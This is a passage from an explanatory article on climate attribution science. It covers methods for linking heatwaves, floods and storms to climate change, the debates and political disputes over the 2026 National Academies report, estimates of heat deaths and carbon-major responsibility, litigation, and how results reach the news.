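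The committee's recommendations include common practices across the field and periodic peer review of the programmes that publish rapid studies. It also recommends that scientists apply several methods to the same event more often, which matters because different methods can give seemingly contradictory answers.

### One heatwave, two answers

In July 2010 an area of high pressure stayed over western Russia for weeks, a pattern meteorologists call a block, and the region had by far its hottest July on record. Two teams published analyses of the heat wave in 2011.

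Randall Dole of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues concluded that the heat was mainly natural. The block explained most of the extreme temperatures, and they found no long-term July warming in the region that could account for heat on this scale. Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reached a conclusion they considered the opposite, estimating a probability of about 80% that the July record would not have been broken without the recent warming.

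Rahmstorf and Coumou simulated many series of Moscow July temperatures, some with the local warming trend and some without, and counted the new heat records in each. The trend multiplied the number of records expected in the latest decade by about five, so about 80% of them (1 − 1/5) would not be expected without it. This percentage is the fraction of attributable risk, calculated here from expected numbers of records.

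Friederike Otto, Myles Allen and colleagues addressed the disagreement in *Reconciling Two Approaches to Attribution of the 2010 Russian Heat Wave* (2012). They used a very large set of atmospheric simulations to compare the 1960s with the 2000s. A July this hot had become about three times as likely, but warming accounted for only a small part of the extra heat. They concluded that the event could owe most of its size to natural variability and most of its probability to outside influence on the climate.

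Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a region's July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and warming has raised the average by 1 °C. One July is then 5 °C hotter than the old average. Warming contributed 1 °C of that, or 20%, so someone asked about the event's size can fairly call it mostly natural.

In the old climate, however, such a July was 2.5 standard deviations above average and had a 0.62% chance of happening in any year. It is now only 2 standard deviations above average and has a 2.3% chance. The probability ratio is 3.7 and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 73%, so it is fair to say that warming accounts for most of the current odds of such a July.

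The teams disagreed about how much Julys in western Russia had warmed, but most of the dispute arose because they asked different questions. Readers of nearly any headline about attribution need to know both the change in likelihood and the change in intensity, because "climate change made it four times more likely" and "climate change made it one degree hotter" can describe the same July and leave very different impressions.

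### Taking the weather pattern as given

Because models simulate the movement of air much less well than its temperature, some scientists prefer not to use them to study changes in circulation. In 2015, Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued for what became known as the storyline approach, in which researchers take the weather pattern behind an event as given and study how a warmer, moister world changed the result. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes have compared it to an autopsy, which establishes how one person died without estimating how often people die that way.

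For a hurricane, a team would proceed roughly like this:

1. It sets up a weather model that reproduces the storm as it happened, with the observed winds and today's sea temperatures and humidity.
2. It estimates how much of the present sea warmth and humidity comes from human-caused warming.
3. It subtracts that amount and runs the model again, keeping the large-scale winds the same.
4. It compares the two storms.

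Kevin Reed and Michael Wehner compared Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022, with the same storm in a preindustrial climate. Ian's rainfall was 18% higher than it would have been in that climate, according to a 2025 article from the Cato Institute. Cato is a libertarian think tank that is critical of event attribution, but the article describes the methods fairly. Linda van Garderen and colleagues used a similar method for European heatwaves, making the large-scale weather in their simulations follow the observed weather.

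A storyline study can be used for an event so unusual that its return period can only be guessed, and it relies on the part of climate physics that scientists understand best. But it does not estimate the event's probability. It cannot detect whether warming has made the weather pattern itself rarer or more common, because it compares the same pattern with and without warming.

Two groups of researchers asked different questions about the floods in Colorado in September 2013. Martin Hoerling and colleagues studied how the odds had changed, and found in their model that climate change had probably made five days of such heavy September rain less likely in that area. Trenberth and his co-authors studied where the water came from, and pointed to unusually warm seas off Mexico that had added a lot of moisture to the air. A resident who wanted to know whether to expect more such floods would need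 Hoerling's kind of answer, while one who wanted to know whether warming had made this flood worse would need Trenberth's.

The choice of method also affects which mistakes scientists are likely to make. A probabilistic study usually assumes that climate change had no effect unless strong evidence shows otherwise, so it will often miss a real influence when the data are noisy. In 2011 Trenberth proposed assuming an influence unless the evidence rules it out, which would produce more false alarms. Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd argue in *Severe Weather Event Attribution* (2019) that social values enter into both approaches. That seems right, since statistics alone cannot determine whether a false alarm or a missed warning does more harm. Cato's article accepts that scientists may change the convention as long as they do so openly, and notes that attribution studies have not reversed it.

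The climate scientist Michael Mann thinks the usual methods miss a large effect of warming on the jet stream. In summer, the jet stream is driven by the temperature difference between the Arctic and the subtropics, which is shrinking as the Arctic warms faster. A weaker jet stream can develop deep waves that get stuck, leaving one region under heat and another under rain for days or weeks. Mann (2026), in *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, says his team found that such episodes had increased from about one per summer to about three over the past half century.

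If climate change is causing that increase, a storyline study would leave out this effect by design, and a probabilistic study would understate it because current models simulate these waves poorly. The committee wrote that nobody had yet definitively linked the change to human-caused warming. Mann considers this too cautious and suspects that political attacks have made scientists timid. But he is defending his own research, and two trends coinciding is weaker evidence than the physics behind hotter heatwaves.

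### Searching the past for the same weather

A third method is to search the historical record for analogues, which are days with nearly the same weather pattern as the event. ClimaMeter, a rapid attribution project that includes the French climate physicist Davide Faranda, uses this method. Zanchi and colleagues also used it for the June 2026 heatwave.

The team starts with a map of air pressure at the time of the event. It divides the past several decades into an earlier and a later period and searches each for the days with the most similar pressure maps. It then compares the temperature, rain and wind on the two sets of days. If the later days are 2 °C hotter under almost the same pressure pattern, that 2 °C is the estimated effect of whatever changed between the periods. The team also checks how close the matches are and whether slow natural swings in the oceans could explain the difference.

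Matching an event to similar past weather can be done very quickly. It uses reconstructions of actual weather, so it doesn't depend on a climate model simulating the event well. Unlike a storyline study, it can also show whether good matches have become more frequent.

The method has considerable limitations. The earlier period was already warmer than the preindustrial climate, so the comparison leaves out part of the human influence. The method cannot separate the effect of greenhouse gases from the effects of other things that changed between the periods, such as air pollution. It also works least well for the rarest weather patterns, which may have no close match in the record.

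These weaknesses differ from those of a fitted curve or a storyline simulation, so agreement between methods is stronger evidence than another run of the same method. Faranda told Inside Climate News that confidence grows when independent methods give similar results for one event. They did for Harvey's rainfall, but nobody has made this comparison for most disasters.

### Do scientists pick the events that will show a signal?

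Attribution scientists study events because they were extreme. Cato's article cites the climate scientist Patrick Brown, who argues that this biases the whole field because nobody studies the disasters that climate change prevented.

The objection is correct for the field's results taken together, and Philip and colleagues said much the same in their protocol. For example, suppose a region used to have ten severe heatwaves and ten severe cold spells per century, and warming has made the heatwaves four times as frequent and the cold spells a quarter as frequent. It now has 40 heatwaves and two or three cold spells per century. A team that studied every one of them without bias would report that climate change made the event more likely in about 94% of cases, even though one of the two hazards has become much rarer.

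The 94% figure is misleading only when someone treats it as a measure of how climate change affects bad weather in general. A tally of attribution studies would not show, for example, that extreme heat worldwide grew in magnitude between 1980 and 2018 while extreme cold declined faster, a finding by Yang Zhang and colleagues that Cato's article cites.

World Weather Attribution has published studies that found no clear human influence on prominent disasters, which a group interested only in raising alarm could have ignored. This counts against the more serious charge, that scientists choose events or withhold results in order to find a human influence. In 2021 the group examined a drought in southern Madagascar that UN officials had described as bringing the country close to the world's first famine caused by climate change. It found that natural variability could explain the lack of rain,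 and that any contribution from climate change was too small to distinguish. After deadly floods in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna in May 2023, it found no detectable increase in such heavy spring rain. It later attributed the 2023 rainfall shortage that restricted shipping through the Panama Canal to El Niño.

Carbon Brief maintains a map of published attribution studies, both rapid and slow. Its November 2024 update covered roughly 750 events and trends from more than 600 studies. Scientists found that climate change made about three-quarters of these events and trends more likely or more severe, and about 9% less likely or less severe. For the rest, they found no discernible human influence or could not reach a conclusion.

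The figures also vary by hazard, as expected from physics. In the map's 2022 edition, scientists had found that climate change worsened more than 90% of the heat events studied but only a little over half of the rain and flood events. If bias were producing the positive results, it would probably have raised the figure for rain and floods as well.

The map isn't enough to settle the matter, because it includes only published studies. If a team drops a study halfway through because the signal looks weak, that study won't appear on the map. Written rules for choosing events, like those the protocol recommends, are the best protection, provided outsiders can compare the rules with the list of events a group actually studied.

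### Results before peer review

World Weather Attribution defends publishing its reports before peer review on the grounds that its methods have already been reviewed, and this defence has mostly held up. A critic of the practice, writing for Cato, knows of no report by the group that changed substantially after later review.

Outside that group there has been at least one serious failure. In September 2018, while Hurricane Florence was still approaching the US coast, a team that included Reed and Wehner used forecasts to estimate that climate change would increase the storm's heaviest rainfall by more than 50%. After the storm, the same scientists published a peer-reviewed analysis that lowered the estimate to about 5%. They corrected their work publicly, but news organisations had already reported the first figure. This was an early attempt to attribute a storm from a forecast, a much less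 established method than the routine analysis of a heatwave.

Cato's article also criticises World Weather Attribution's study of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The group examined links between global temperature and factors such as fire weather, rainfall and the length of the dry season. None of the links was statistically significant by itself. The group still expressed high confidence that climate change had made the fires more likely, because the results mostly pointed the same way and agreed with earlier research.

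Several weak indications that agree may add up to strong evidence, but only to the extent that they are independent. Fire weather, drought and a longer dry season overlap a good deal, and a single unusual run of years could affect all three. "High confidence" therefore seems too strong, although the direction of the result is plausible. The National Academies' proposal for periodic peer review would suit cases like this, since reviewers could examine how a programme combines its evidence without delaying each study.

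### The apparent conflict with the IPCC

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, is the field's most persistent critic. In *Weather Attribution Alchemy*, he lists headlines such as one saying that climate change made an Amazon drought 30 times more likely, and argues that the IPCC's assessments make much weaker claims. The discrepancy has also troubled some climate scientists. Kate Marvel of NASA told the National Academies committee in March 2025 that it was "something I have really struggled with", according to *Behind the Curtain* (2025) in The Honest Broker, Pielke's own newsletter.

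In its latest full assessment, the IPCC firmly attributed changes in extreme heat and cold to human influence. Its findings on other hazards are patchier. According to Cato's summary, the panel attributed regional increases in extreme rain to human influence only in northern Europe and central North America, and found limited evidence of any trend in river floods, hail or tornadoes.

Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish detecting a trend from estimating an effect. Allen's loaded die illustrates the difference. If a die is weighted slightly towards six, twenty rolls will probably not reveal it, because the results of so few rolls vary too much by chance. But someone who cuts the die open and weighs the pieces can still work out the odds.

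The IPCC's trend assessments look for changes in the record of past events, while event attribution also uses physical knowledge and simulations. Even Cato's article includes the caveat that the absence of an observed trend does not mean there is no trend. The IPCC has high confidence in event attribution findings that climate change has increased the rain from tropical cyclones, even though it has low confidence in attributing long-term trends in the storms' frequency or intensity.

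Pielke's objection has merit where observations show no clear trend, because the result then rests almost entirely on models, and the weather record can't show whether they are wrong. The objection has little force for heat, where observations and models largely agree. A large probability ratio for a drought or flood in a region with short records deserves much more doubt than one for heat.

### Motives, and the fight over the 2026 report

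The remaining objection is that the field exists to persuade the public or to win lawsuits. Rapid groups publish while an event is fresh in people's minds, and Cato's article argues that this explains their haste better than any need to inform rebuilding. Hurrell disputes the legal motive in Politico's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026), saying that the research began as an attempt to understand human-caused climate change and its impacts, and that he never thought of it as devised for legal cases.

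That is probably a fair description of most scientists in the field, but it leaves out some of the history, because Allen's founding article was about liability and World Weather Attribution is open about the reason for its timing. Someone with a stake in the result can still calculate it correctly, and other scientists can repeat the calculation. Motive matters most in choices that have no single right answer, such as how to define the event or whether to lead with the probability ratio or the change in degrees, and readers are entitled to examine those choices more closely.

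The charge became a national political dispute when the National Academies took up the subject. In November 2024, on the day the committee first met, Pielke accused the institution of "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation". Two people later left the panel. One was the lead scientist of a climate litigation hub at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*, reports that the Academies removed her in January 2025, the same day an oil industry blog criticised her for saying that attribution science had a role in litigation. The other resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the Trump administration would target the panel.

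In *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report*, Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026) found that Argus Insight, an opposition research firm, had sent at least nine records requests to public universities where panel members worked. Former White House aides from President Trump's first term helped found the firm. Alice Hill, a former judge who worked on climate policy under President Obama, told the reporters that the aim was to keep attribution science out of court.

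Republican leaders of the House Science Committee argued in an April 2026 letter to the Academies that several panel members had ties to nonprofits that support lawsuits against oil companies, and that the Academies' rules required members only to disclose such non-financial conflicts (House Science Committee, *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Attribution Committee*, 2026). They also questioned whether the panel had an appropriate range of perspectives. After the panel's report was published, the conservative Washington Free Beacon reported that the people thanked in it included a lawyer involved in suits against oil companies (Catenacci, *High-Profile Report Linking Extreme Weather to Human-Caused Climate Change Lists Lawyer Suing*, 2026).

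The Academies replied that they were following their normal procedures, including peer review. Harvey and Hiar (2026) note in *National Academies finds growing evidence linking climate change to disasters* that the report mentions litigation as one use of the science but does not endorse it or recommend how anyone should apply the results. On the day the report came out, the House committee's leaders threatened to use further oversight powers to obtain documents that the Academies regard as confidential. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the report's opponents of protecting big polluters.

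The critics' concern about the panel's make-up is reasonable, since an assessment that courts may rely on should look impartial. They have been less convincing in arguing that the panel's make-up distorted the findings. A panel trying to help plaintiffs would have had little reason to stress how weak the evidence is for tornadoes, or to ask rapid attribution groups to submit to more peer review.

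Three days after the report appeared, Trump ordered officials to consider cutting off the National Academies' federal funding. He was objecting to a different publication, a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for federal judges. The Federal Judicial Center, which produces the manual with the Academies, had removed the chapter in January after Republican attorneys general objected to it. The Academies kept it on their website until August, when they took it down pending a review of how they had produced it. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Academies said the review was not about the validity of climate science.

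The critics in that case later had stronger evidence, when House Judiciary Committee investigators released emails about Michael Burger, a lawyer who represents governments suing fossil fuel companies. According to *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026), the Academies had invited Burger to write the chapter, the Judicial Center ruled him out as an author because of his litigation work, and he kept contributing to the drafts anyway. The manual's other authors had defended the chapter's peer review as extensive and rigorous in an open letter in March, six months before the emails came out.

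## From extreme weather to deaths, costs and named emitters

The lawyers in that dispute need more than a probability ratio for a heatwave, because a plaintiff has to show harm, put a figure on it and connect it to a defendant. Impact attribution extends event attribution from the weather to the harm it causes, such as deaths or economic losses. Some scientists then assign shares of that harm to the companies that sold the fossil fuels. Heat deaths are the natural place to begin because scientists attribute heat more confidently than any other extreme weather.

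### Two totals and a subtraction

Doctors rarely record heat as the main cause of a death. Hot weather strains the heart and kidneys and worsens existing illnesses, so doctors are more likely to list the illness on the death certificate. Epidemiologists therefore estimate heat deaths statistically, by fitting a curve to years of daily temperatures and death counts for a city. The curve is usually U-shaped, with the fewest deaths at a mild temperature and more on colder or hotter days. In France, deaths are lowest when the daily maximum is about 20 °C, according to research that Tandon describes.

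Impact attribution uses the curve twice:

1. Researchers read off the heat deaths for each day at the temperature actually observed, and add them up.
2. They lower each day's temperature by the amount that climate change has added, which they take from event attribution.
3. They read off the deaths at these lower temperatures and add them up again.
4. They subtract the second total from the first.

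Suppose that deaths in an invented city are lowest at 20 °C and that climate change has made every day 2 °C hotter. Three days of its summer might look like this:

| Day's temperature | Heat deaths | Heat deaths if 2 °C cooler | Due to climate change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 26 °C | 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 30 °C | 30 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| All three | 44 | 26 | 18 | 41% |

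Climate change causes the most deaths on the hottest day, but it accounts for a smaller share of deaths then than on other days, because 28 °C, the temperature without climate change, would also have been dangerous. In real results too, a low percentage can accompany a very large number of additional deaths.

### Paris and London in 2003

*Attributing human mortality during extreme heat waves to anthropogenic climate change* (Mitchell, Heaviside and colleagues, 2016) was the first study to attribute deaths from a particular heatwave to climate change. It examined the summer of 2003, whose odds Stott and colleagues had estimated twelve years earlier. Mitchell's team used volunteers' computers to simulate that year thousands of times, with and without human influence on the climate. They measured heat by apparent temperature, which includes humidity. Above about 24 °C, each further degree raised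 deaths by about 2.4% in Paris and 1.5% in London.

They estimated that the summer's heat killed about 735 people in central Paris and 315 in Greater London. They attributed 506 (±51) of the Paris deaths and 64 (±3) of the London deaths to climate change. Those margins reflect only the climate simulations. If uncertainty in the mortality curve is also included, the central estimate for Paris could range from 410 to 602.

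Mitchell and colleagues worked out how much more likely a summer with that many heat deaths had become, converted this into a fraction of attributable risk (0.70 for Paris and 0.20 for London), and multiplied the death toll by that fraction. This can give a very different answer from subtracting one total from another. If summers with at least 44 heat deaths had become four times as likely in the invented city, the fraction would be 0.75 and the method would attribute 33 deaths to climate change, where subtraction gives 18. The answer is higher because multiplying in effect treats a cooler summer with 26 deaths as though nobody had died in it.

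The London figure also fits badly with another result in the paper. Mitchell and colleagues report that a summer as deadly as London's went from once in 7 years to once in 2.5 years. Those return periods imply a fraction of about 0.64, which would make the count about 200 deaths instead of 64. The Paris return periods, 300 and 70 years, imply 0.77, reasonably close to the fraction the team used. The Paris count therefore seems safer to cite, as long as readers know how the team got it.

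### Europe in the summers of 2025 and 2026

Nine years later, researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine quickly produced such an estimate for the heat in 12 European cities from 23 June to 2 July 2025. They attributed about 1,500 of roughly 2,300 deaths to climate change. PreventionWeb's *Climate change tripled heat-related deaths in early summer European heatwave* calls their work the first rapid study to estimate a heatwave's climate-related deaths.

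That September the team extended the work to the whole summer and to 854 cities, which hold about 30% of Europe's population. Imperial's Grantham Institute published the results as *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025). The researchers estimated local warming for each city and month from two sets of observations and 38 climate models, following the World Weather Attribution protocol. On average the cities were 1.9 °C hotter in June, 2.2 °C in July and 2.3 °C in August than they would have been without climate change. They subtracted each city's estimated warming from its daily temperatures and applied separate mortality curves for five age groups.

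They estimated 24,404 heat deaths (95% range 21,968 to 26,806) and attributed 68% of them, or 16,496, to climate change. Without climate change there would have been about 7,900 deaths, hence the phrase "more than tripled" in the title. The report's summary gives the attributed deaths as 16,469, apparently because someone swapped two digits, and Eos repeated that figure in the headline *Climate change may have killed 16,469 people in Europe this summer* (2025). The error is small compared with the uncertainty of more than a thousand deaths either way, but reporting a modelled estimate to the last digit can make it look more precise than it is.

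The summer of 2026 was the hottest on record in western Europe. In October, *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* (Barnes, Masselot and colleagues) estimated 50,391 heat deaths (46,026 to 53,878) in the same 854 cities between June and August. It attributed 32,619 of them, or 65% (53% to 73%), to climate change. People aged 85 or over accounted for 22,502 of the deaths. The team assumed a population of 173 million, compared with 158 million in 2025, but this explains only a small part of the doubling.

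Almost a third of the deaths occurred between 17 June and 1 July, when the heatwave described earlier was at its worst. The share due to climate change in those two weeks was only 57%. The highest shares, 80% or 81%, were in Estonia, Bulgaria and Finland. Summers there were comparatively cool, so without warming, temperatures would barely have reached the level at which heat starts to cause deaths.

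Britain had the same contrast within a few weeks. In their July study of England and Wales, Barnes and colleagues attributed 327 of 553 heat deaths in the May heatwave to climate change (59%), and 825 of 2,183 in the far hotter June one (38%). They also found that nights as hot as those in June would have been essentially impossible without human-caused warming. But they estimated that a cooler June heatwave, without that warming, would still have killed more than 1,300 people, so the finding about hot nights does not mean that climate change caused all the June deaths.

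### How far the counts can be trusted

The figure of 50,391 is an estimate rather than a count of individual deaths. Tandon quotes Garyfallos Konstantinoudis of Imperial, who worked on all of these recent estimates, saying there is "no ground truth" for heat deaths. Counting death certificates gives very low figures. After a heatwave in the United States in July 2026, officials reported 29 deaths from heat-related illness in New Jersey and three in New York.

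The main alternative is to count excess deaths, meaning all deaths in a period minus the number expected. Germany recorded 23,932 deaths in the week of 22 to 28 June 2026, against an average of 18,179 for that week in the previous four years, an excess of 5,753. A German public health institute used a statistical model to estimate that heat caused 5,120 deaths that week. The excess can include deaths unrelated to heat, and it depends on the years chosen for comparison. The World Health Organization first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany over two years of the Covid-19 pandemic, but eventually lowered its estimate to 102,000 after statisticians objected to its assumptions.

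Britain provided a fairly good test of the models. When the July study appeared, a blog post by Oxford academics objected that its roughly 2,700 UK deaths did not show up in provisional national death figures. At the end of the month the UK Health Security Agency, working from death records, estimated 2,877 heat deaths in England alone. Antonio Gasparrini, one of the modellers, called the two figures "spectacularly close". The June estimates were close, at 2,183 from the model and 2,124 from the agency. For May the model estimated only 553 deaths, compared with the agency's 753, even though the model also covered Wales.

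Death records can check only the first of the two totals, however. The second is an estimate for a hypothetical summer without the warming, and the attributed share depends on it. In the Grantham Institute report, the main result was 68%, with a published range of 64% to 71%. The share rose to 77% when the researchers estimated warming from observations alone, and fell to 41% when they also counted deaths on cool summer days, some of which warming prevents. The choice of method therefore matters more than the statistical uncertainty.

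The mortality curves are also a weakness because they use deaths only up to 2019. Urban Journalism Network's *The most dangerously hot summer that Europe has experienced* points out that if a city has since opened cool rooms or begun checking on elderly residents, its curve should now be flatter and the model will predict too many deaths. Some other errors lead to underestimates. The 2025 team assumed a constant underlying death rate, which probably made its total too low, and climate models are known to underestimate how fast Europe is warming.

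The method also applies the same curve to both worlds. People who had lived with cooler summers might have coped worse with a given temperature, as northern Europeans tend to today. If so, the calculation undercounts heat deaths in the cooler world and somewhat overstates the share due to climate change. Climate change still very likely caused a large share of Europe's recent heat deaths. "About two-thirds" is a reasonable central estimate, but the method isn't precise enough to support the second digit of "65%".

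### From emissions to companies

Linking extreme weather to a particular emitter requires one more counterfactual. Researchers imagine a world in which one company never extracted its fuel but everyone else emitted as they did, or one in which that company's emissions were the only ones. They estimate how much the company's emissions changed the global temperature, then how much that change affected a particular heatwave.

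*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) did this for 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023 and for 180 "carbon majors", the large producers of fossil fuels and cement. Climate change had made all 213 heatwaves more likely and more intense, and about a quarter would have been virtually impossible without it. The paper traced half of the increase in intensity since 1850–1900 to the carbon majors. Each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the preindustrial climate.

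Emissions linked to the Saudi state oil company, Saudi Aramco, made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, according to Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms*. But of the 1.7 °C that climate change added to the 213 heatwaves on average, those emissions accounted for only 0.04 °C, a difference few people would notice.

The toy heatwave with a bounded tail shows how both statements can be true. Its upper limit in the preindustrial climate was 40.5 °C, so a day of 40.52 °C had a probability of zero. Adding 0.04 °C to every day raises the limit to 40.54 °C. That makes the same day possible and the probability ratio infinite, but we would still expect such a day only about once in seven trillion years. One company's emissions can "make possible" a heatwave in this sense without making it at all likely. The contribution in degrees is much more informative. Scientific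 American notes that the uncertainty for many individual producers is high, mostly because the most extreme heatwaves are rare.

The list of heatwaves also has gaps, because the analysis cannot include heatwaves that nobody reported. In a 2026 conference abstract, Quilcaille and colleagues called for more complete records. The team also attributed the emissions from burning products to their producers. Someone else might assign them to the power station, the driver or the government that subsidised the fuel, and climate physics cannot settle who is responsible.

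In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin used the same subtraction as for deaths to estimate economic losses. They removed one company's emissions from a simple climate model, estimated how much milder the hottest days would have been around the world, and applied an observed relationship between extreme heat and economic growth. They concluded that emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. The upper figure is more than four times the lower one, and the calculation includes uncertainty about both the climate and the economic effects of heat.

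### In court

Callahan and Mankin open with Allen's 2003 question about liability and argue that science is no longer the obstacle to establishing it. Judges have accepted parts of the argument, but a claim can fail before they consider the attribution evidence.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He wanted it to pay about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a swollen glacial lake, in line with its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm held that a large emitter can, in principle, be liable under German civil law for harm on another continent. But it dismissed his claim because it estimated only about a 1% chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years. The court therefore did not have to decide how much of the danger was due to climate change or to RWE.

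Two months later the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on the duties of states. It said science could often establish whether an event was attributable to climate change, but how much of the damage a particular state had caused would have to be proved case by case.

In the United States, companies and local governments have spent years arguing over which courts should hear climate suits and whether federal law blocks them, leaving fewer chances to test the science at trial. In May 2025, Misti Leon filed a suit in Washington State against several oil companies over the death of her mother, Juliana, who died from overheating in Seattle during the June 2021 heatwave.

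World Weather Attribution had found that the heatwave would have been virtually impossible without climate change. For British Columbia, just across the border, a later study that Tandon cites attributed only 11% to 15% of the deaths to global warming. A lawyer for the family would prefer the first result, and a lawyer for the companies would prefer the second, since 11% to 15% is far below the 50% that corresponds to a doubling of risk. Neither result can show whether a particular woman would have survived a cooler heatwave.

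### A death toll and a culprit

These results look much more usable to a news editor than a return period. In the study of Norwegian newspapers described earlier, Galtung and Ruge also argued that events become news more easily when readers can see them as the work of particular people. With an estimate of deaths and an attribution to producers, a reporter can write about victims and whom to hold responsible. ABC News could run the headline *Climate change blamed for two-thirds of heat deaths in Europe* (2026) without explaining probability. The Urban Journalism Network now gives reporters estimates for their own cities, such as more than 2,500 heat deaths in Paris in the summer of 2026, or 43 in Stockholm, 34 of them due to climate change.

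The advantage is plausible but has limits. Reporters cannot interview the families of those 34 people in Stockholm, because nobody knows which of the 43 they were. A company's share of a heatwave may be a few hundredths of a degree. Reporting the 10,000-fold increase in odds instead makes a more striking headline but gives readers a less accurate idea of what happened.

Barnes, Konstantinoudis and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-real-time attribution of mortality to extreme heat* that their 2025 estimates received "widespread media attention", and they take this as a sign of how important timely information is for public awareness. They did not measure whether anyone who saw the coverage became more aware of the danger or more worried about it.

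## How attribution results reach the news

Media attention is easier to measure than awareness because researchers can count articles in an archive. Those who have done so find that journalists report on rapid studies promptly and describe them fairly accurately. They also find that most stories about heatwaves do not mention climate change.

### From the research team to the reporter

World Weather Attribution publishes quickly so that its results arrive before the event is "merely a distant memory in the public mind", as van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues put it. The Cato Institute article points out that the group's study of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires came out before firefighters had fully extinguished them. On the day the group released its result for the June 2026 heatwave, Carbon Brief included it in a review of the press coverage.

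The team has its scientific report ready at the same time as the popular story, partly because the report helps the team write the story. Otto, Cullen and van Oldenborgh write in *Answering the attribution question while the world is listening* that they found it very hard to go straight from numbers and graphs to a popular article. The scientists condense the report into a short summary of key messages, which most reporters will work from.

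Other organisations help distribute the results. *Is it climate change?* (Painter, Ettinger and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2019 a non-governmental organisation promoted World Weather Attribution's studies to journalists in some countries. The Science Media Centre in London also regularly sent British reporters quotes from scientists about that summer's heat, and some appeared word for word in the articles.

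### What drops out on the way

Attribution results can lose important details before journalists report them, as happened with World Weather Attribution's study of the July 2019 heatwave. The scientists estimated that climate change had made such heat about 100 times more likely in France and the Netherlands (at least 10 times), and about 10 times more likely in the UK and Germany (at least 3 times). Oxford University's news item announced that climate change had made the "European heatwave" 100 times more likely. The headline left out both lower bounds and gave British readers a figure ten times the estimate for their own country.

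A year later, when the heatwave was no longer news, the team reported in a journal article that the increase was at least two- to threefold for the British weather station and threefold for the German one.

News articles rarely use the technical terms either. Painter and colleagues found the phrase "return period" or "return time" in only 2 of the 90 British articles that linked the 2019 heat to climate change, although some others explained the idea in plain words. The most common expression of uncertainty was a general remark that linking one event to climate change is complicated, which appeared in a quarter of the articles from all four countries they studied. Such a remark is less informative than an estimate like "at least 3 times, and probably about 10".

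News reports can also omit the definition of the event. Some reports on the June 2026 heatwave, for example, applied the figure for hot nights to the heatwave as a whole. Reports can leave out vulnerability too. In *Seizing the teachable moment*, a doctoral thesis on communicating climate change after extreme weather, Ettinger (2023) found that attribution results can grab attention, but advised communicators to separate the role of climate change from those of exposure and vulnerability, which a single ratio can't do.

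World Weather Attribution sometimes leads with vulnerability. The title of its August 2026 study of floods in Assam, in north-east India, blamed high exposure and structural vulnerability for the damage, "amid uncertain rainfall trends". Because the trends were so uncertain, the group had no strong ratio to put in the headline instead.

A hurried headline could also easily misreport an inconclusive result as a finding that climate change had no effect. Maarten van Aalst stresses the difference between the two in the Climate Centre's *Climate scientists on the ‘tricks of the trade’ for attribution studies* (2020).

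### Advice for journalists

In its guide for reporters, World Weather Attribution warns against three common mistakes: ignoring climate change as a cause, blaming it without giving evidence, and presenting it as the only cause (Reuters Institute, *Reporting extreme weather*). *(Un)Natural Disasters* (2016), published by the UN's weather agency, the WMO, described a similar confusion among the public and even some meteorologists. Training for journalists continues, and in 2026 a panel at a conference of environmental journalists in Chicago discussed how to use attribution science in reporting (Ironside, 2026).

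Even a fast study comes out too late for news reports in the first days of a disaster. On 23 June 2026, American evening news programmes led with severe weather and did not mention climate change, according to SEJ's *Covering the Impact of Climate Change Without Mentioning Climate Change* (2026). World Weather Attribution published its analysis of the European heat three days later.

Andrew Pershing of the research group Climate Central argues in HEATED's *The media is still falling short on climate* that reporters don't need to wait, because the link between climate change and extreme heat or heavy rain is already strong enough to state. That advice is sound for heat but riskier for a single downpour. After the 2023 rain in Emilia-Romagna, for example, scientists looked for an increase in such rain and could not detect one.

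### A score for every day's weather

Climate Central has tried to eliminate the wait for attribution results. Its Climate Shift Index, launched in 2022, scores each day's temperatures anywhere in the world from −5 to +5 based on how climate change has altered their frequency. Pershing said in BNN Bloomberg's *Maps show how climate change influences today’s temperatures across the US* that the group wanted to "make a statement about any temperature", including ordinary and cool ones.

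Climate Central calculates the index like this:

1. It takes the day's forecast temperature for a place from a weather model.
2. It looks up how often that temperature occurs there in 22 climate models, each run with and without historical greenhouse gas emissions, and divides the first frequency by the second.
3. It makes a separate estimate from the past 30 years of daily temperatures. To do this, it works out how much the place warms for each degree of global warming, removes the human-caused part, and compares the frequencies with and without it.
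4. It averages the estimates from models and observations. If the methods disagree about whether climate change played a role, the score is zero.

Suppose a town used to reach 90 °F (32 °C) on one June day a year and now does so on three. A 90 °F day in June then scores 3, and the fraction of attributable risk is two-thirds. A score of −2 means climate change has made the temperature half as common.

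The top score, 5, covers any increase of fivefold or more. Climate Central designed the system for common temperatures and treats days that score 5 as candidates for a detailed study using the statistics of extremes. In 2021, 99% of daily high temperatures in the United States scored between −4 and 4. Highs that scored 3 were about nine times as common as those that scored −3.

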